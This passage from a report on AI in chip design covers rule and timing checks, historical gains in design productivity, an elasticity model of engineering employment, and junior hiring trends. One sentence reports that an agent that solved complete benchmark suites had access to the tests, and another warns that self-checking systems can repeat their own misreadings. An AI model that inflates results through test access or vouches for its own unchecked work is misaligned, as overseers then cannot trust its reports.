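In all these systems, a conventional tool makes the final check. A rule checker verifies NVCell's layouts, and commercial software finishes and measures AlphaChip's. ChipArc's layout loop works the same way. These checks are needed because a chip must meet the factory's requirements exactly. If a router with an error rate of one in a million makes ten million connections, it leaves about ten faults, and one short circuit can ruin the chip. A path that is even one picosecond too slow fails its timing check.

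Timing analysis and rule checks also rely on models of the physical chip, so they are imperfect. But they apply the same rules to every wire, use data from the factory and include safety margins. A neural network that is right on average can still be wrong about the one path that limits the clock.

Some of what a model has learned also stops applying with every new manufacturing process. Goldie and colleagues, defending AlphaChip, note that below about 10 nanometres, factories often print a single layer with several masks. This makes routing difficult at lower densities, so a cost function tuned for 7 nanometres may need different weights at 45. The same argument applies to a model trained on a 7-nanometre process and used on a later one. A new process has few finished designs to learn from, and those belong to competing companies. Open designs mostly use 28-nanometre or older processes.

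A search method adapts to a new manufacturing process more easily than a predictor, because it runs that process's tools on every candidate and learns from the results. This is slow, so learned predictors remain attractive despite their errors. Engineers can use a model to choose which thousand layouts to try, but the layout they send to the factory must still pass the timing and design-rule checks.

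## What automation does to the work of chip engineers

In the early 1980s, engineers drew most digital circuits gate by gate as schematics, and layout designers drew the shapes for each layer of the chip. Over the next ten to fifteen years, synthesis, placement and routing programs took over both tasks for most digital logic, but chip companies kept hiring engineers. This is the closest precedent for what language models may do to the profession.

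### What the earlier tools did to productivity and cost

Automatic placement and routing of standard cells spread during the 1980s, and companies began selling logic synthesis tools late in the decade. An engineer who once drew an adder gate by gate could now write `a + b` and let the tool choose the gates. The *Design* chapter (2001) of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the chip industry's shared forecast, dates this way of working to 1990. For the roadmap, the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated how many gates one designer could complete in a year and how much each later change in design methods raised that number.

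| Year | Change | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Design in RTL | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Design teams run place and route themselves | 5,550 |
| 1995 | "Tall thin" engineers, who each cover several stages | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of blocks with up to 75,000 gates | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of blocks with up to a million gates | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from RTL to finished layout | 91,000 |

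Designing a million gates took a year's work by 250 designers in 1990 and by 11 in 2001. Much of the gain came from reusing small blocks, which multiplied output by 4.4, nearly as much as the other four changes combined.

As an example, the roadmap used these rates to estimate the cost of designing a three-million-gate chip for a handheld organiser. On its assumptions, a designer cost about $460,000 a year in 2001, including salary, overheads and tools. At 91,000 gates per designer a year, the chip would take 33 designer-years and cost about $15 million, compared with 750 designer-years and about $342 million at the 1990 rate.

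Later estimates from the same roadmap show even larger gaps. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity*, a consumer chip cost about $40 million to design in 2011 and would have cost $7.7 billion without the tools introduced since 1993. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* puts the design cost at $45.4 million for 2013, including software, and at $3.4 billion for 2028 if the tools had stopped improving.

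These billions in savings are hypothetical, because no company would have paid $342 million to design an organiser chip. Without the tools, it would have built a simpler chip or done the work in software. The productivity rates are also uncertain, since a Japanese industry group put output in 1999 at six times Dataquest's figure for newly designed logic. The roadmap also argued for more investment in design tools, which was a reason to present their value as favourably as possible.

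The estimates imply that thirty-three designers could finish about 130,000 gates in a year in 1990 and three million in 2001. Companies used the higher productivity to build larger chips, and the cost of designing one chip did not fall. The roadmap's targets continued this pattern, keeping the team at ten people and raising the amount of logic each person produced about a hundredfold by 2016.

### Which jobs shrank and which grew

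Drawing digital layout by hand almost disappeared as a job, though hand layout survived for analogue circuits and standard cells. Other engineers moved to writing RTL, setting constraints for the design tools and reading their reports, and EDA companies hired people to write those tools.

Verification grew the most. According to the roadmap, microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as design engineers by 2001. The change came later across chips of all kinds. Siemens reports that between 2007 and 2020, demand for design engineers grew by about 3% a year and demand for verification engineers by 6.8%, until the average project had about equal numbers of both. Over those 13 years, demand rose 47% for design engineers and 135% for verification engineers, which implies that there were about six verification engineers for every ten designers in 2007.

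Synthesis helped cause this growth by letting a designer produce far more logic, which somebody then had to check. The 2001 roadmap predicted that automation would help with the checking too. It forecast an "intelligent testbench" for 2003 that would divide a design into blocks, run the right verification tools on each and track coverage, making designers 37.5% more productive. In 2026, EDA companies describe their verification agents in much the same way. Verification tools improved in the meantime, but teams still needed more verification engineers.

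### How cheaper design can raise or lower employment

A tool that does part of an engineer's work affects employment in three ways. It displaces labour, because each chip takes fewer hours to design. It makes chips cheaper to design, so companies may order more of them. It can also create new tasks, as synthesis did when engineers began writing timing constraints for it.

The first two effects pull in opposite directions, and a small model shows which is stronger. Suppose labour makes up a share s of the cost of a design, and a new tool leaves a fraction h of the labour. Relative to before, the cost of a design is

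c = 1 − s(1 − h)

and employment is

E = h × c^(−ε)

where ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which the number of designs rises when their cost falls by 1%. If labour is 60% of the cost and the tool halves it, c is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, a fall of 30%. Each design now needs half as many engineers, so employment holds only if the number of designs doubles. That requires an elasticity of ln 2 / ln(1/0.7), or about 1.9.

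| Elasticity | Number of designs (before = 100) | Employment (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 60 |
| 1 | 143 | 71 |
| 1.9 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 292 | 146 |

The 60% share is plausible, since salaries and overheads made up about two thirds of design cost in the 2001 roadmap and tools the rest. But the price of the tool and the cost of masks both raise the break-even elasticity. If the toolmaker charges a third of the saving, the cost falls by only 20% and the elasticity has to be 3.1. If the customer must also pay $25 for masks on every $100 of design cost, halving the labour lowers the total from $125 to $95, and the break-even elasticity is 2.5.

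Data from the 1990s don't show the true elasticity. By the roadmap's figures, the cost of designing a gate fell from about $70 to $5 between 1990 and 2001, and the number of gates on a chip rose enormously. But each gate was also getting cheaper to manufacture, so cheaper design doesn't explain all of that growth. Manufacturing costs per transistor now fall much more slowly, which removes some of the growth in demand that absorbed earlier productivity gains.

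New tasks are harder to express in a formula. Someone still has to write a precise request for agents such as Verkor's and HORIZON and, in Verkor's case, review the results. This is skilled work, but one person may be able to do it for a design that used to require a team.

The size of the displacement depends on which tasks the tool speeds up. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) cites an estimate that computer hardware engineers will gain most in debugging. In Siemens's 2022 survey, Foster found that verification engineers spend more time on debugging than on anything else. By the earlier breakdown, debugging takes about 36% of verification time, or 18% of the whole project, so halving it would save 9% of the total work. An agent would also have to speed up many other tasks to halve the labour per chip.

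### Employment, pay and shortages

No official US statistic counts chip designers alone. The closest occupation is computer hardware engineer, which also covers people who design circuit boards and routers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 82,660 computer hardware engineers in May 2023, of whom 15,100 worked for makers of semiconductors and other electronic components. The bureau probably counts some chip designers as electronics engineers, and its figures leave out the many who work in Asia, Europe and Israel.

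Computer hardware engineering has long been a small occupation, and twenty years of better tools have not changed its size much. It had about 74,000 jobs in 2002, and an earlier edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Hardware Engineers* gives 70,000 for 2010.

WageDex's *Computer Hardware Engineer Salary*, which republishes the bureau's data, lists 76,660 jobs in May 2025, 7% fewer than in 2023. The 2023 count has a standard error of 2.3%, and if the 2025 count is about as precise, chance probably does not explain the whole fall. Median pay rose 17% over the same two years, from $138,080 to $161,740.

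Rising pay suggests that employers still wanted these engineers. IT Brew's *Hardware engineers got a pay bump in 2025* (2026) reports 15% pay growth in 2025 on the salary website Levels.fyi, which attributes it to demand for AI infrastructure. The website's median was $225,000, far above the official median, so its users probably work for unusually well-paying companies. A median also rises when companies hire fewer juniors, even if nobody gets a raise. Figures for the whole occupation cannot show whether the increase came from demand or from reduced junior hiring.

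Official projections are optimistic but contain little about AI. In *Computer Hardware Engineers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by 7% between 2023 and 2033, from 84,100 to 90,200. It also projects about 5,000 openings a year, most of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. Machovec and colleagues explain that demand for electronics in electric vehicles and other products should outweigh the productivity gains from AI.

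These projections assume that technology advances at its historical pace. According to the technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August for the decade to 2035, the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster. The bureau adjusts its models for a new technology only when it has clear evidence about it. For example, it rightly ignored predictions about self-driving trucks, and the number of heavy-truck drivers grew from 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

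The bureau did adjust for digital cameras but still expected too little change. Machovec and colleagues recall that it projected a 23.6% fall in photo-processing jobs between 2004 and 2014. The number actually fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800. The 7% growth projected for hardware engineers is best read as an estimate of what happens if AI changes their work no faster than earlier tools did.

The chip industry expects a shortage of workers. In 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which lobbies for American chip companies, and the consultancy Oxford Economics forecast that the US industry would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and might fail to fill 67,000 of them. The forecast includes factory technicians as well as engineers, and it predates agents that could write and test RTL. A forecast shortage also helps justify public money for training and easier immigration for engineers,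 both of which benefit SIA's members.

A shortage of engineers could also serve as an excuse for poor results. In his comments on the 2026 survey for Siemens, Foster calls a lack of verification engineers one of several tempting but too simple explanations for falling first-silicon success.

The job cuts that Intel and Synopsys announced in 2025 are not good evidence of how AI affects chip engineers' jobs. Intel was losing money when it said in July that it would reduce its core workforce to about 75,000 by the end of the year. Synopsys had just bought the engineering-software company Ansys when it said in November that it would cut about 10% of its staff. Layoffs at single firms are also a poor guide to demand in the profession, because laid-off engineers may have found work at other chip companies.

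### Young workers

If AI is reducing demand for engineers, the effect may appear first among people looking for their first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect across the US economy using payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for other employers. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which measures how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up.

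Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110, with November 2022 set to 100). Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

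Employers mostly created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rose where they mainly use it as an aid. Base pay hardly changed, so the rising pay of hardware engineers does not rule out a similar fall in junior hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these findings as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it persists when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations, and it has grown from 15%, by the same measure, in the data to July 2025.

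Findings elsewhere are mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year, so any decline that began earlier must have had another cause. The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and young people's hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

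None of these findings is specific to chip engineers, and there are reasons to expect either a stronger or a weaker effect on them. RTL is text that a simulator can check, so writing it is a natural task for an agent. The leading uses of AI in the Siemens EDA survey, such as debugging and writing tests, are also common work for new verification engineers. The exposure ratings may also understate the risk. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine several such ratings, and the bureau notes that the theoretical ones assume AI abilities from mid-2023 or earlier. Engineers then still had to run the tools for the model, as in the Chip-Chat project.

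Much knowledge about chip design stays inside companies, so language models have had less chance to learn it than to learn ordinary software. Demand for AI chips is also unusually strong, which may be hiding an effect of automation on hiring that would appear in a slump. A fall in junior hiring at chip companies is therefore plausible but unproven. Payroll data for hardware engineers by age would test this most directly.

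### Fewer engineers, more chips, or hardly any engineers

The case for fewer engineers per chip rests on tasks that have already become faster. NVCell does months of layout work overnight, and Tenstorrent reported verifying some blocks up to four times faster with ChipStack. Verkor describes a future in which five to ten experts guide an agent to design a production chip, whereas a leading-edge design now takes hundreds of people. Masks, software and factory capacity remain expensive, so the number of new chips may grow slowly. With an elasticity of 1 and half the labour per chip, employment would fall by 29%.

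The average project employed more engineers in 2020 than in 2007, which weighs against this forecast. Companies also have plenty of unfinished work for engineers whose time a tool frees up. Because the first-silicon success rate is so low, a manager may prefer to keep the team and test the next chip more thoroughly.

The best reason to forecast many more chips with about as many engineers is that many companies currently do without their own chip. According to the 2001 roadmap, design cost determines whether a company builds a new chip or puts its idea into software on a standard one. If designing a chip became much cheaper, many companies that now buy general-purpose processors could order one suited to their product. The Cadence customers that Matt Graham described have already increased their chip output at least sixfold, well above the doubling in the example.

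However, these are only some of Cadence's customers, and their staff did not grow in proportion. Most companies without a chip also lack the software for one, and that software can cost more than verification. The forecast is more convincing for older manufacturing processes, where masks are cheap and engineers' time is a larger share of the cost.

Replacing engineers almost entirely requires models to take over verification as well. The startup Cognichip already sells its product as able to do this. In Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, Cognichip's chief product officer, Stelios Diamantidis, says engineers choose the requirements and architecture, and the system writes the RTL, estimates power and area, and verifies the result. "We do not try to turn the designer into a verification engineer", Diamantidis says, because the system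 checks its own work.

The strongest argument for this forecast is the speed of recent progress. In little more than a year, the best results on CVDP's code problems rose from solving about a third of them to solving complete suites, though the agent that did so had access to the tests. Growth in demand would also do much less to protect jobs. If a tool removes 95% of the labour, the cost of a design in the earlier example falls to 43% of its old level, and companies would have to order 20 times as many designs to keep employment the same. The break-even elasticity rises from 1.9 to 3.5. The cost cannot fall below the 40% that was never labour, so as the remaining labour approaches zero, no elasticity is high enough to maintain employment.

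But a system that checks its own work can repeat a misreading in both the design and the test, and Cognichip has an interest in calling the problem solved. In a March 2026 talk, NVIDIA's Bill Dally called designing a graphics processor from a prompt a distant goal, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Models have improved a great deal since then, so Dally may already be too cautious about their ability to write RTL. That is less clear for verification, where benchmark scores are weaker evidence.

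### How new experts would learn

Chip engineers learn much of their trade on the job. A new engineer typically gets a small block to write or test, then spends months finding out why tests fail. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can write down and teach, and makes the experience of senior staff more valuable. If that is right, a company gains by giving small blocks and failed tests to an agent and having a senior engineer review the results. But new engineers then lose the work they learn from, so the company stops producing senior engineers.

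The official projections suggest that the loss would build up slowly. About 610 of the 5,000 annual openings for hardware engineers come from growth, so roughly 4,400 people leave the occupation each year. If graduates normally replace all of them, and hiring fell 19% below that level, matching the gap in the Stanford data, the occupation would lose about 830 people a year, or 8,300 after ten years. That is only a tenth of the total, but all of the missing engineers would have had up to ten years' experience, and companies choose their next project leaders from that group.

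A single company has little reason to prevent this. Training a junior engineer is expensive, and the engineer can then leave for a competitor. As long as experienced engineers are available, each company does better by hiring them and leaving the training to others.

Earlier automation gives some reason for calm. Most digital designers today have never drawn a layout by hand, and they build far larger chips than the people who did. A language model assistant such as ChipNeMo can also help new engineers learn by answering questions that would otherwise take up a senior colleague's time. With such help, a new engineer might start on a whole block instead of a small part of one.

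The comparison with layout is imperfect, though, because there is no proof that RTL matches a specification written in English. Designers could forget how to draw gates because an equivalence checker proves that the netlist matches their RTL. Someone still has to notice that "counts to 10" has two meanings, or that a proven property is irrelevant, and engineers mostly learn to spot such problems by tracing failures to their causes.

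The loss of junior work would therefore do the most harm if agents wrote nearly all the code and tests but still made mistakes that only an expert could find. If models learned to verify chips reliably on their own, companies would need fewer such experts. A company that doubts this will happen soon could reserve some debugging for juniors, though its current projects would take longer.
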